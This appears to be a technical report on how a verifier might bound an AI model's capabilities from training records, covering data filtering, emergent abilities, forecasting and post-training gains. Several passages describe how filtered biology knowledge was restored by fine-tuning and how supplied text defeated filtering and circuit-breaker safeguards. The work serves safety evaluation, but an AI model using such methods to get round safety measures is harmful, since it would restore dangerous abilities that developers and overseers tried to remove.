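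None of the models had more than 14 billion parameters, and most of the tests were multiple-choice. The models' practice was also far less extensive than the reinforcement learning that separates o3 from GPT-4o, so the result does not refute Kaplan's objection that loss gives no upper bound on capability.

### Whether a missing subject limits an ability

The most useful inference for a verifier would be that a model cannot do something because its training data did not cover it. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025) tested this with weapons-relevant biology, training 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens, using either the full data or a filtered version.

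The filter flagged any document that contained at least two terms from a list of technical terms. The strict version removed every flagged document, which amounted to 8.4% of all documents in the main stage of pretraining and 9.4% in a shorter final stage. A milder version used a small classifier in the final stage to keep flagged documents that looked harmless, and removed 5.0% of the documents in that stage. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the compute used for training.

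O'Brien and colleagues measured the models' knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of relatively harmless facts related to biological threats. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on this test, compared with 25% for random guessing, so they removed questions that models could answer without seeing the question. They also used a harder version, in which the model had to judge each answer without seeing the others, and the filtered models scored no better than chance on it. The filtered models showed no apparent loss of general knowledge.

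The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the models on 305 million tokens of scientific text about the removed subjects. The filtered models still showed substantial resistance to relearning it after 10,000 steps, whereas earlier safeguards added after pretraining usually failed within several hundred. Fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia text did not restore the knowledge.

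This is strong evidence against accidental recovery, but a determined developer could do much more. The attack took about 17 hours on two chips and used only 0.055% as many tokens as the original training. O'Brien and colleagues accept that a few thousand more steps would cost an attacker very little. They think obtaining good text would be harder, since the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make. That cost would deter an amateur, but not a frontier developer or a government.

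Filtering also failed when the information was in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models did well when given the relevant abstract, so they could still use facts they had not learned in training. A model with a search tool could find many such facts. O'Brien and colleagues respond that a person could use the same tool, so the model would add little. This argument is less reassuring for a model that can combine information from hundreds of papers.

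A second safeguard, circuit breaking, scrambles a model's internal processing of dangerous text. It made the filtered models worse at using the abstracts, but no combination of safeguards withstood an attack that used both fine-tuning and supplied text.

More recent work suggests that some effects of filtering disappear much faster. *DETER* (2026) filtered medical text from a model's pretraining data, then fine-tuned the model on medical papers. At the largest scale tested, the model needed only 100,000 tokens of fine-tuning to match the loss on medical text of a model trained on unfiltered data. When the model was also trained during pretraining to predict medical text badly, it needed 2.09 million tokens, still only 0.010% of the pretraining total.

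The two results may be compatible. A model can lower its loss on medical papers by learning their vocabulary and style, without learning the facts that a test covers. A verifier should therefore not treat a high loss on a subject as proof that the model lacks the ability, or a quick fall in that loss as proof that the model has regained the ability.

How well filtering works also depends on the kind of ability. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts found in a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as producing toxic text. Hacking probably falls somewhere between the two. Removing reports of known security flaws would take some facts out of the training data, but a model trained on a lot of ordinary code might still find new flaws.

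### Why filtered data may still contain the subject

No filter catches all the unwanted text in a training corpus. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) cites a filter that caught 98% of the unwanted documents, but only 44% of the documents it removed were unwanted. It removed more than 8% of the data. If we take that share as exactly 8% and assume all documents are the same length, the filter would leave about 360 million unwanted tokens in a corpus of 500 billion, and about 11 billion in a corpus as large as DeepSeek-V3's with the same share of unwanted text.

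Source names can also fail to show that the training data covers a subject. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) notes that unwanted passages often occur in otherwise harmless documents, and that early language models sometimes acquired knowledge that seemed to be absent from their training data.

A developer's statement that it filtered harmful content may not cover content related to the ability in question. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses that description for removing duplicates, personal data and sexual content, and leaves detection of individual harms for the future. O'Brien and colleagues found in 2025 that several frontier developers mentioned filtering, but none gave precise details of what they had removed or how well the filter worked. The verifier needs to know the filter's rules, its measured error rates and what it removed, and should also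 do its own search of the remaining text.

### How synthetic data weakens the record

Synthetic text makes the list much harder to interpret, because a verifier can infer little about the text's content from its origin. An entry such as "10 billion tokens of synthetic textbooks" does not show whether the model that wrote them had learned and reproduced facts that the developer filtered out of its other data. The verifier needs the text itself and, ideally, the data list of the model that wrote it. That model may also have been trained on synthetic text, and another company may hold its training records.

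Even false synthetic text can raise a model's test scores. O'Brien and colleagues used another model to rewrite biology papers with deliberate errors, hoping to further reduce their filtered models' knowledge of the subject. Training on the rewritten papers often raised the models' scores on the biology test instead. The researchers suspect that the text taught the models enough about the subject to exploit shortcuts in the test. The verifier would have been wrong to assume that false text is harmless, and perhaps also to treat the higher scores as evidence of knowledge.

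Synthetic data can also make the more quantitative methods less reliable. A mixing law fitted to human-written mathematics may not apply to worked solutions written by a model, although both might be listed as "mathematics". Developers can also train a model on the test task without adding a source that looks like exam practice, by rewriting ordinary documents as questions and answers. Stability AI rewrote some of StableLM 2's pretraining data in this way.

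| Inference from the data list | Support | Effect of synthetic data |
|---|---|---|
| A large share of a subject means lower loss on it | Strong for small models | The label may not describe the text |
| Models with the same data and similar losses have similar test losses | Strong for small models | Two synthetic sets with the same name may differ |
| One corpus will produce a better model than another | Moderate, up to 1 billion parameters | Largely untested |
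| Exam-style data inflates scores relative to other models | Strong for two tests | Practice material is harder to recognise |
| A filtered model lacks particular facts | Moderate, if the filter was accurate and the model has no outside information | The facts may return through another model's text |
| A filtered model could not regain an ability | Weak | Another model can supply the training material |

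A verifier can therefore raise the upper limit for a skill when the list shows unusually heavy training on it, but should rarely lower the limit because a subject is missing. The case for lowering it would be strongest with a test of specific facts, if the model has no search tools and the verifier has inspected the filtered text and confirmed that no later training restored the subject. The lowered limit would apply only to that version of the model.

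## Handling abilities that appear suddenly

An upper limit on a model's abilities, even one adjusted for the training data, comes from a curve fitted to earlier models. Such a curve does not predict emergence, in which performance on a task stays near chance in smaller models and then rises quickly beyond some scale. The training records may look smooth throughout.

The loss can hide a sudden gain in ability because it is an average over many easy tokens. If a model suddenly acquires a skill that matters for one token in 10,000, and its loss on those tokens falls from 3.5 to 0.5, the average falls by only 0.0003, which is too small to notice in a loss reported to three decimal places.

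*Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023) describes a version of BERT, an early language model, whose validation loss fell smoothly while its performance on phrases improved in clear jumps. In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (2025), Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra argue that such jumps are frequent and that averaging the loss hides them. Their method sorts text into groups whose loss changed in similar ways during training. In tests on arithmetic and English, the groups matched recognisable skills. A verifier with checkpoints could use the method to find jumps that have already happened, but not to predict the next one.

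### The original finding

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) lists dozens of abilities that were absent in smaller models and present in larger ones. The table gives the training compute of the first model to show each of four abilities.

| Ability | First model to show it | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Adding and subtracting three-digit numbers | GPT-3, 13 billion parameters | 2.3 × 10^22 |
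| Scoring above chance on MMLU | GPT-3, 175 billion parameters | 3.1 × 10^23 |
| Answering truthfully where people often err (TruthfulQA) | Gopher | 5.0 × 10^23 |
| Telling whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences (Word in Context) | PaLM | 2.5 × 10^24 |

The last case shows that a score can stay flat as models grow and still rise with more compute. The largest GPT-3 did no better than chance on Word in Context when given only one example. Its developers suspected that the model's design or training objective was the cause, and suggested a different kind of model. Google's PaLM later scored above chance with the same basic design and about eight times as much compute.

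The compute at which an ability appears also varies between model families. Three-digit arithmetic appeared at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP in GPT-3 but at about 10^23 in Google's LaMDA, and Wei and colleagues expect better data to lower the compute needed. Whether a training technique helps can depend on scale too. In one study they cite, fine-tuning on instructions made models worse at 7 × 10^21 FLOP or less and better at 10^23. So a verifier who finds a technique useless on small models can't assume it would be useless on the large one.

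### The reply that harsh scoring creates the jumps

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), blame the way researchers score the tests. Many tests give credit only if every part of an answer is right. If an answer has L parts and the model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others, then

chance of a fully correct answer = p^L

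The same formula applies to a task with 20 steps that must all succeed.

| Chance of success on each step | Average number of failed steps | Chance of completing the task |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 4.0 | 1% |
| 0.90 | 2.0 | 12% |
| 0.98 | 0.4 | 67% |

The success rate per step improves gradually, while the score for the whole task appears to rise suddenly. Small tests exaggerate the effect. A model with a 1% chance of completing the task would fail all 100 attempts about 37% of the time, and a tester might then conclude that it could not do the task at all.

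Schaeffer and colleagues tested this explanation on GPT-3 models doing arithmetic. When they counted wrong digits instead of requiring a perfect answer, the jump became a smooth improvement. When they kept the strict scoring but used many more questions, even the smallest model scored above chance. They also found that over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities in BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, appeared under two scoring rules. One required an exact match with the right answer, and the other marked multiple-choice answers as right or wrong.

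The 92% figure shows where people had reported jumps, but it doesn't measure how many would disappear under other scoring. To test whether jumps would disappear, the researchers used the smoother Brier score to rescore LaMDA on tests where it had shown them, and they did. Wei and colleagues had already found on six tasks that the loss on correct answers could improve while test scores stayed at chance, but they could not use the loss to predict when the scores would rise.

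### Why the reply does not rescue a verifier

A verifier usually cares whether a model can complete the whole task. An attacker who completes only 18 of the 20 steps needed to break into a network has not broken in. If a model's success rate on each step rises from 90% to 98%, its chance of completing all 20 rises from 12% to 67%, so smooth improvement on the steps can still produce a sudden increase in danger. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) similarly point out in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* that the measure that matters for policy may itself be all-or-nothing.

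Success rates on individual steps can still help, because a verifier can extrapolate them before any model completes the task. But the forecast has to be precise. If the verifier predicts a success rate of 0.97 per step, the formula gives a 54% chance of completing the task. An error of 0.01 in either direction changes that to 44% or 67%.

The formula also assumes that steps succeed or fail independently, which Schaeffer and colleagues admit is untrue. Suppose a model attempts a 20-step task. On half of its attempts it finds the right approach and completes every step, while on the other half each step has a 0.80 chance of success. Its average success rate per step is 0.90, so the formula gives a 12% chance of completing the task, but the actual chance is 51%.

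A single hard step can cause the opposite error. If 19 steps always succeed and one always fails, the average success rate per step is 0.95 and the formula predicts 36%, although the model never completes the task. If its successor learns that step, the task success rate rises from zero to 100%. The verifier should therefore score each step separately and look for the one that prevents completion.

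### Jumps that remain under smoother measures

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) advises checking whether a sudden jump in ability persists when researchers change the scoring, separate easy questions from hard ones, or reword the prompt. It also advises looking for a mechanism inside the model. Some jumps persist through at least the change in scoring.

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained more than 30 models on the same mixture of English and Chinese text and gave them 12 tests. On eight tests, scores improved from the start as the pretraining loss fell. On MMLU, on a Chinese exam benchmark, and on the English and Chinese versions of GSM8K, scores stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, whatever the model's size, and then rose.

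Smoother scoring did not remove the threshold. On the two exam benchmarks, the average probability of the correct answer also stayed flat until the loss reached about 2.2. The Brier score, where lower is better, improved earlier, but this did not reflect any knowledge. On a question with four options, a model that spreads its probability evenly scores 0.75. A model that puts all its probability on an option chosen at random averages 1.5. A model can therefore halve its score just by becoming less confident in its guesses.

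A threshold like this is useful once one model has crossed it. If a developer's next model will have a lower loss on the same text, the verifier should assume it will have the ability too. But the first crossing could not be predicted from the test scores of smaller models. The 28 smaller models in the group, trained on up to 500 billion tokens, all scored close to chance on the four tests. Du and colleagues add that further thresholds may or may not exist at larger scales.

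Part of the MMLU threshold may come from the question format, since models as small as Bhagia and colleagues' do no better than chance when they have to answer with a letter. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on models' inner workings, concludes that scoring explains some reported jumps but not all. Researchers still can't tell which of the remaining jumps reflect a real change inside the model.

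### Runs that differ only in their random seed

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, offer an explanation neither side of this dispute had considered. They trained small models to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. For each model size, they trained 200 models that differed only in random seed. At many sizes the models formed two groups, one that could add the longer numbers and one that mostly could not.

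The share of models that succeeded rose gradually with size. The most common result, however, switched from failure to success at a certain size, so a researcher who trained only one model per size would probably have seen a sudden jump. The first successes came at sizes where most models still failed.

Suppose a model learns a skill in 5% of small training runs, 20% of medium runs and 90% of large runs. A verifier with one run of each size has a 68% chance of seeing the skill only in the large run. To have a 95% chance of seeing the skill at least once, the verifier would need 59 small runs or 14 medium runs, and few developers repeat a run that often.

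Zhao and colleagues found a similar split in a real language model. They reset the last layers of the half-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-0.5B in 80 different ways and trained each copy on news text mixed with MMLU questions. When MMLU made up 10% of the mixture, some copies scored near zero because they did not give valid answers, while others scored at chance or above. All copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model scored at chance or above. The smaller model's copies also fell into two groups by their loss on correct answers, but not by their training loss, which formed a single smooth distribution.

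This experiment mostly shows models learning or failing to learn an answer format, and it did not train them from scratch. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used models that were trained from scratch, with ten public training runs of Pythia at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. One task was to continue a repeated sequence. All ten runs at the two largest sizes learned to do this, but some smaller models never did. The ability appeared abruptly and at different points in training, though earlier on average in larger models.

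If this also holds for frontier models, finding that one model lacks an ability does not show that a second model trained by the same recipe lacks it too. The best possible forecast for an ability near its threshold would then be a probability.

### Fine-tuning smaller models to see what is coming

Snell and colleagues tried to predict a jump using only models that had not yet made it. They noticed that fine-tuning a model on a task brings the jump forward, so that weaker models start to succeed. The more examples they used, the earlier the jump came. Their method has four steps:

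1. Take checkpoints of a small model that scores near chance on the task.
2. Fine-tune each checkpoint on different numbers of examples.
3. For each number of examples, find the pretraining loss at which scores begin to rise.
4. Extend the trend down to the few examples that fit in a prompt.

They fitted two formulas together:

score = B + A × max(E − loss, 0)

E = k × (log D)^α + C

E is the loss at which the score begins to rise, D is the number of examples, B is the score before the rise, and the other letters are fitted constants. If E is 2.30 with 2,000 examples, 2.20 with 500 and 2.10 with 125, each fourfold cut in examples lowers E by 0.10. If α is 1, E will be about 1.87 with the five examples in a prompt, so an ordinary model should start to succeed when its loss falls below that.

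The researchers fitted the formulas to checkpoints of a model with 3 billion parameters and checked the predictions against models with 7 and 13 billion.

| Test | How far ahead the method worked (ratio of compute) |
|---|---|
| MMLU | 4.3 |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 3.9 |
| CoLA (judging whether sentences are grammatical) | 2.3 |
| CommonsenseQA | 1.9 |

If training compute grows 4.5-fold a year and methods improve threefold, effective compute grows 13.5-fold a year, so a factor of 4.3 gives about seven months' warning and a factor of 1.9 about three. Snell and colleagues also counted a prediction as successful if it was within 0.1 nats, which may be too generous for large models. According to the original formula, lowering the loss by that amount at Chinchilla's scale takes more than ten times as much compute.

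They then applied the method to APPS, a set of difficult programming problems that even the largest Llama 2 model, with 70 billion parameters, almost never solved. They predicted that Llama 2 models would begin to succeed at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. Meta never trained a Llama 2 model that large, so nobody can check the prediction.

The method requires the developer's weights and often a few hundred examples, which are hard to obtain for dangerous skills. Snell and colleagues warn that it may not work for models trained by distillation or for agents that must combine many skills.

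### Signals inside the model

Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, looked for early signs of a sudden ability within a single training run. He trained 30 two-layer models that differed only in their seeds and watched for the ability to continue a repeated sequence. Before this ability appears, part of the model learns to attend to the previous token. That signal came a median of 975 steps before the ability, or about 15% of the run. A rule based on the training loss ranked the runs equally well but gave only 50 steps of warning.

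Howe fixed the forecasting rule in advance and tested it on a wider model and a new artificial language. The ability appeared within the predicted interval in 19 of 20 runs. Across 80 runs with various settings, the ability typically appeared after about 1.19 times as many steps as the signal.

The signal can also give false alarms. Howe designed a language in which attending to the previous token was useful for other reasons, and prevented ten models from learning to continue sequences. The signal still appeared in all ten. Requiring an early trace of the behaviour as well as the signal removed the false alarms. The study is a single-author preprint about one simple ability, and Howe limits his claim to small models and named abilities with known precursors.

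Baherwani and colleagues traced the jumps in Pythia to attention patterns. When they copied the patterns from the first checkpoint with an ability into the checkpoint before it, the earlier model showed the ability too. This is good evidence of the cause, but the method can't forecast a jump because it requires a checkpoint from after the jump.

| Warning sign | How far ahead | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
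| Most steps succeed while the whole task fails | Not measured | The verifier must be able to score steps separately |
| Loss approaches a known threshold | As far as the verifier can forecast the loss | An earlier, comparable model must have shown the ability |
| Fine-tuned small models or early checkpoints succeed | 1.9 to 4.3 times the compute | Needs weights and examples |
| A few of many small runs succeed | Not measured | Needs many runs with different seeds |
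| A known internal precursor appears | About 1.2 times the training steps | Known for few abilities, tested mainly on tiny models |

### Whether better measures will be enough

Schaeffer told Stanford HAI, the university's institute for AI research, that the mirage of sudden abilities exists only because of the metrics programmers chose. OpenAI's HumanEval forecast and Patel and colleagues' measures based on expert solutions give this optimistic view some support, because both detect progress that a pass-or-fail score misses.

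Quanta Magazine reported that other scientists thought the work on metrics did not fully dispel the idea of emergence. OpenAI's forecast excluded the hardest problems, and Snell and colleagues could predict a jump no further ahead than 4.3 times the compute. Random differences between runs also limit any forecast near a threshold.

More fundamentally, all these methods work only if someone has named the ability first. Wei and colleagues note that nobody knows the full range of tasks a language model can do from a prompt, and Pachocki says the same of the abilities that falling losses brought to OpenAI's models. Better measures should therefore help with skills already on a verifier's list, such as finding security flaws, especially those that break down into steps, but they offer little protection against an ability nobody has thought to measure.

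### What to state when there is no sign

If other models have already shown the ability, the verifier can compare the new model's compute with theirs and allow a margin for error. Suppose the ability first appeared in comparable models at an effective compute of 3 × 10^25 FLOP. The gap between GPT-3 and LaMDA on arithmetic suggests a margin of at least a factor of five, although one pair of model families is weak evidence. A new model with 10^25 FLOP might then have the ability, because five times its compute is above the threshold. A model with 5 × 10^24 FLOP would be below the threshold even after the adjustment.

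Adding a margin of compute does not help if every known model scores at chance, because the fitted curve is flat and the estimate stays at chance. The verifier then needs evidence from fine-tuning. If fine-tuned checkpoints show no sign of the ability, a cautious verifier would extend that result only to models with 1.9 times as much compute, the shortest warning fine-tuning gave in Snell and colleagues' tests. To cover a finished run, the verifier would need a checkpoint from about 53% of the way through. Even a factor of 4.3 would require one from 23% of the way through, so tiny models from the same family are not enough.

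Without such evidence, the verifier should state no bound for that ability and ask for direct tests. This mainly affects frontier models. If evaluators have thoroughly tested several larger models built by similar methods and found no sign of the ability, a smaller model probably lacks it too, unless its developer trained it specifically for that skill.

The statement should specify the ability, the evidence and the point beyond which it no longer applies. For example, it could read, "Checkpoints with up to 6 × 10^24 FLOP, fine-tuned on 300 examples, could not complete the task. We extend this finding to models built in the same way with up to 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, and state no bound above that."

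## Allowing for post-training, tools and inference compute

The largest errors in a bound based on pretraining records come from what happens after pretraining. A developer can make a model much stronger by using a little more compute on post-training, without changing the pretraining loss, as OpenAI did between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Users can then raise its capabilities further by giving it tools and letting it work for longer, months after the verifier's inspection. The verifier therefore has to add an allowance to the bound, and needs a common unit for measuring these very different kinds of gains.

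### Compute-equivalent gain

That unit is the compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which training compute would have to grow to match the benefit of some other improvement. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, set out four steps for calculating it:

1. Train a model as efficiently as possible with compute C and measure its score.
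2. Add the improvement and measure the new score.
3. Estimate the compute C′ that a model without the improvement would need to reach the new score.
4. Divide C′ by C.

Suppose that ordinary models score 40% on a test with 10^24 FLOP and 50% with 10^25, and that the score rises evenly with the logarithm of compute. If a calculator lifts the smaller model to 47%, an ordinary model would need 5 × 10^24 FLOP to match it, so the gain is a factor of 5.

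Davidson and colleagues applied the method to published results on improvements to finished models. The table gives some of their estimates.

| Improvement | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost (share of training compute) | Cost of each use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning to use a calculator, search engine and other tools (Toolformer) | Over 20 on facts, mathematics and dates | 0.1% | Unchanged |
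| Prompting the model to think step by step | Over 9 on many benchmarks | None | 10 times |
| A second model picks the best of 100 answers | Over 26 on a mathematics benchmark | 0.05% | 200 times |
| An agent scaffold (LATS) | Over 10 on programming problems | None | 80 times |
| Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned scientific text | About 5 in science, over 67 in mathematics | 10% | Unchanged |
| Fine-tuning on human examples and ratings (InstructGPT) | Over 3,900 at following instructions, none on many other tests | 0.31% | Unchanged |

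Toolformer's fine-tuning would add only 0.1% to a count of training compute, but the model's effective compute on factual questions rose more than twentyfold. So even an accurate compute log is a poor guide to the effects of post-training.

These figures are now mainly of historical interest. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments and had little confidence in any single estimate. Many of the estimates are lower bounds, because the published results showed only that the improved model beat some larger one. A gain can also be limited to a narrow range of tasks, as the InstructGPT row shows. More pretraining helps with nearly everything, so an improvement that matches 20 times the compute on one benchmark is worth less than 20 times the compute overall.

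### The gain from reasoning training

The usual estimate for reasoning models is a gain of about 10. It comes from Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (August 2025), which compared pairs of models before and after reasoning training. In the best-known pair, GPT-4o and o1, the score rose from 48% to 77% on the science questions of GPQA Diamond and from 50% to 95% on the hardest problems in the MATH benchmark. Epoch AI thinks the reasoning training probably took less than 10% of the compute used to pretrain GPT-4o, and that using the same amount for more pretraining would have changed the scores very little.

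Epoch AI converted the scores into compute by fitting a sigmoid to the scores of earlier GPT models and finding the pretraining compute at which the curve reached o1's score. On GPQA Diamond, this was about nine times GPT-4o's compute. Across several model pairs and three benchmarks, the estimates ranged from 1 to 100 times.

The calculation assumes that o1 started from GPT-4o, which is Epoch AI's best guess. A similar guess is that Claude 3.7 Sonnet is the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with some reasoning training. Anthropic describes Claude 3.7 Sonnet without extended thinking as an upgraded version of the older model, which makes this guess plausible but does not confirm it. Pairing o3 with GPT-4o is less certain, because o3 may have started from GPT-4.1.

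Part of the gain from reasoning training comes from longer answers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet can answer with or without extended thinking, which let Epoch AI separate the effects of the training and the extra tokens. Each contributed about half of the gain. Since gains multiply, a total gain of a factor of 10 would mean a factor of about 3.2 from each. A verifier who allows a factor of 10 for reasoning training and then a further factor for longer answers would count some of the gain twice.

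The gain also depends on the task. About 10% of the benchmarks that Epoch AI examined showed essentially no improvement, and scores on a test of guessing where a photograph was taken hardly rose. Mathematics and programming gained most, probably because a program can check the answers, which provides a clear reward. A program can also check success at many hacking tasks, so a verifier worried about cyberattacks should assume a gain near the top of the range.

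### Scaling laws for reinforcement learning

An average gain of 10 describes models from 2024 and early 2025. Developers have since spent far more on reinforcement learning, and a verifier would like to know how much further the gains go. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours looking for a formula. They settled on a sigmoid:

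R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R is the share of held-out problems that the model solves after reinforcement learning with compute C, and R₀ is the share it solved at the start. A is the ceiling, the share it would solve with unlimited training. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises.

Suppose a model starts by solving 20% of the problems, its ceiling is 60%, C_mid is 5,000 GPU-hours and B is 1. It then solves 40% after 5,000 GPU-hours, 52% after 20,000, 56% after 50,000 and 58% after 100,000.

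Khatri and colleagues combined the best training choices they found into a recipe called ScaleRL and tested whether early results predicted later ones. For a model with 8 billion parameters, they fitted a curve to results from the first 50,000 GPU-hours and extended it to 100,000. For a larger mixture-of-experts model, they fitted a curve to the first 16,000 GPU-hours of results and extended it to 45,000. In both cases the later results closely followed the curves.

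The fit holds for one model, one set of training problems and one recipe. Other recipes had different ceilings, and some that looked better early on had lower ones. Calculating the model's final layer at higher numerical precision raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%. The forecasts also extended only two or three times beyond the compute range used for the fit, whereas OpenAI increased its reinforcement learning compute more than tenfold between o1 and o3. The held-out problems came from the same collection as the training problems, so the curve predicts success only on similar problems.

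Other researchers have fitted different curves. Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, trained 63 models on mathematics and found that the failure rate fell as a power of compute:

log(failure rate) = −k × log C + constant

If k is 0.1, ten times the compute cuts failures by about 21%. They used models with up to 32 billion parameters to estimate how k depends on model size, then predicted the results for a model with 72 billion. k rose with model size but levelled off beyond 32 billion parameters. The same form of law fitted Llama 3 models. They also found that training on the same problems up to 25 times did no significant harm, so a short list of training problems is no sign that a developer did little reinforcement learning.

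The choice of curve matters for an upper bound. In the example above, a straight line (on a logarithmic scale) through the results at 20,000 and 50,000 GPU-hours predicts 60% at 100,000, close to the sigmoid's 58%. At a million GPU-hours, the line predicts 71% and the sigmoid 60%. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, compared the two shapes on real training runs and found that which one better predicted later results depended on the mixture of training problems and on the benchmark, so a cautious verifier would use the higher of the two predictions.

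There may be no general scaling law for reinforcement learning. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) trained agents to play two video games. They could predict the results of runs with up to 100 times more compute, but only after replacing the games' own scores with Elo ratings, which measure how often one agent beats another. In one of the games, the best model size did not rise steadily with compute, and the researchers argue that scaling laws will not exist for every environment. If a company trains on thousands of environments, as Anthropic does, probably only some of them follow a scaling law.

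Post-training logs are also harder to interpret than pretraining logs. In *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026), forecasters saw the settings and the first 20% of a training run and had to predict the rest. On loss curves, the best language model's errors were 66% smaller than those from repeating the last value, and the best curve-fitting method's were 62% smaller. On reinforcement learning rewards, the reductions were 43% and 13%, respectively. No method reliably predicted which runs would fail.

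A verifier inspecting a finished model can read how its training run ended from the log. The forecasts help estimate what the developer, or anyone else with the weights, could achieve by continuing the run.

### What pretraining loss predicts after reinforcement learning

Kaplan's main objection to pretraining loss was that it does not reflect the gains from reinforcement learning. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* that pretraining loss can still predict which models will be best after reinforcement learning. They used chess because a program can check every move and small models play well enough to be worth studying. They pretrained models with between 5 million and 1 billion parameters on records of human games. They then took models of four sizes, from 20 million to 680 million parameters, at various stages of pretraining,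 and trained them on puzzles, rewarding them only if every move was right.

The models with lower pretraining loss solved more puzzles after reinforcement learning. The rank correlation between loss and puzzles solved was −0.93 when the models had received little reinforcement learning (10^16 FLOP) and −0.99 when they had received a lot (10^20 FLOP). Loss was less predictive of the models' scores before reinforcement learning. Shen and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained each of 14 checkpoints of a 1-billion-parameter language model on mathematics problems.

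They combined the results in one formula:

score = f(pretraining loss) + g × (log₁₀ C_RL − log₁₀ C_ref)

C_RL is the compute spent on reinforcement learning, and C_ref is a fixed reference amount. The function f gives the score when C_RL equals C_ref. The slope g is the gain in score from each tenfold increase in C_RL, and it was larger for models pretrained on more text.

This strengthens the case for ranking models by loss. If two developers use similar post-training, the model with the lower loss will probably be stronger, and heavy reinforcement learning makes that inference more reliable. But Kaplan's objection still stands, because the formula implies that if g is 8 points, two models with the same loss will differ by 16 points when one has had 100 times as much reinforcement learning. The verifier therefore needs both the loss from the checkpoint and C_RL from the post-training log.

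The chess models all had the same data and training recipe, but a verifier can't assume that two companies' models do. The formula also holds only over a limited range. It failed on easy puzzles, where the stronger models had nearly perfect scores, and it can't be used to predict where the gains end. Shen and colleagues expect the best share of compute for reinforcement learning to grow with the total budget, from about 20% to 28% over the range they simulated. If that continues at larger scales, the record of reinforcement learning, which is the part a verifier can read least well, will become more important.

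### Does reinforcement learning teach anything new?

Pachocki and Kaplan disagreed about whether post-training draws out abilities that pretraining created or adds new ones. If it only draws them out, the verifier can estimate the gain directly by letting the pretrained checkpoint attempt each problem many times and counting a problem as solved if any attempt succeeds. A model that solves a problem on 0.5% of attempts has a 99.4% chance of solving it at least once in 1,024 attempts. Reinforcement learning might make that rare success reliable, but it would not enable the model to solve problems that the checkpoint could not.

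Cheng and colleagues tested models from two families this way. Most often, reinforcement learning raised the success rate on a single attempt and lowered the share of problems solved within 1,024 attempts, which fits the view that it makes solutions the model could already find more likely. But on BoxNet, a planning task that the pretrained Qwen model rarely solved, reinforcement learning raised the share solved within 1,024 attempts from 34% to 51%. The success rate on a single attempt rose from 3.8% to 9.9%, still far below the 34% solved within 1,024 attempts before reinforcement learning.

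The method may therefore give a reasonable bound on what the trained model does in one attempt, but too low a bound on what a persistent user could get from it. Shen and colleagues' results also suggest this. On easy chess puzzles, training mostly reinforced correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard ones, it sometimes promoted correct moves that previously had a probability below 5%, and sometimes reinforced wrong ones. Cheng and colleagues trained for only 200 steps, and neither study shows what happens after the much longer runs at leading companies.

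The verifier can also infer little about a model's ability in one subject from its training on another. Tan and colleagues found that training on mathematics produced negligible gains elsewhere. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, Qwen and Gemma models trained on the same mathematics problems had scores that moved in opposite directions on many other tests. The verifier should make separate allowances for skills that the developer trained directly and for those it did not.

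### Trading training compute for inference compute

A deployed model's performance depends on how much inference compute the user pays for. In *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, Ord (2025) warns that this could undermine thresholds based on training compute. In his example, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP might use 10,000 times more inference compute to perform like one trained with 10^27. That would be too expensive for everyday use, but someone seeking help with a single dangerous task could afford it.

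Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, used public benchmark results to test this trade-off during a fellowship at MIRI. He concluded that a model trained with a tenth of the compute needs about 25 times (10^1.4) as much inference to perform equally well. To score 70% on GPQA Diamond, the best models trained with about 10^25 FLOP needed 111,300 tokens, and those trained with about 10^24 needed 1.6 million. The second figure is only about 14 times the first (10^1.16), so the true factor may be lower than he states. Both 14 and 25 fall within an older estimate of 10 to 100 by Epoch AI researchers. The analysis also counts tokens rather than operations, and a smaller model uses fewer operations per token, so the increase in inference compute is smaller still.

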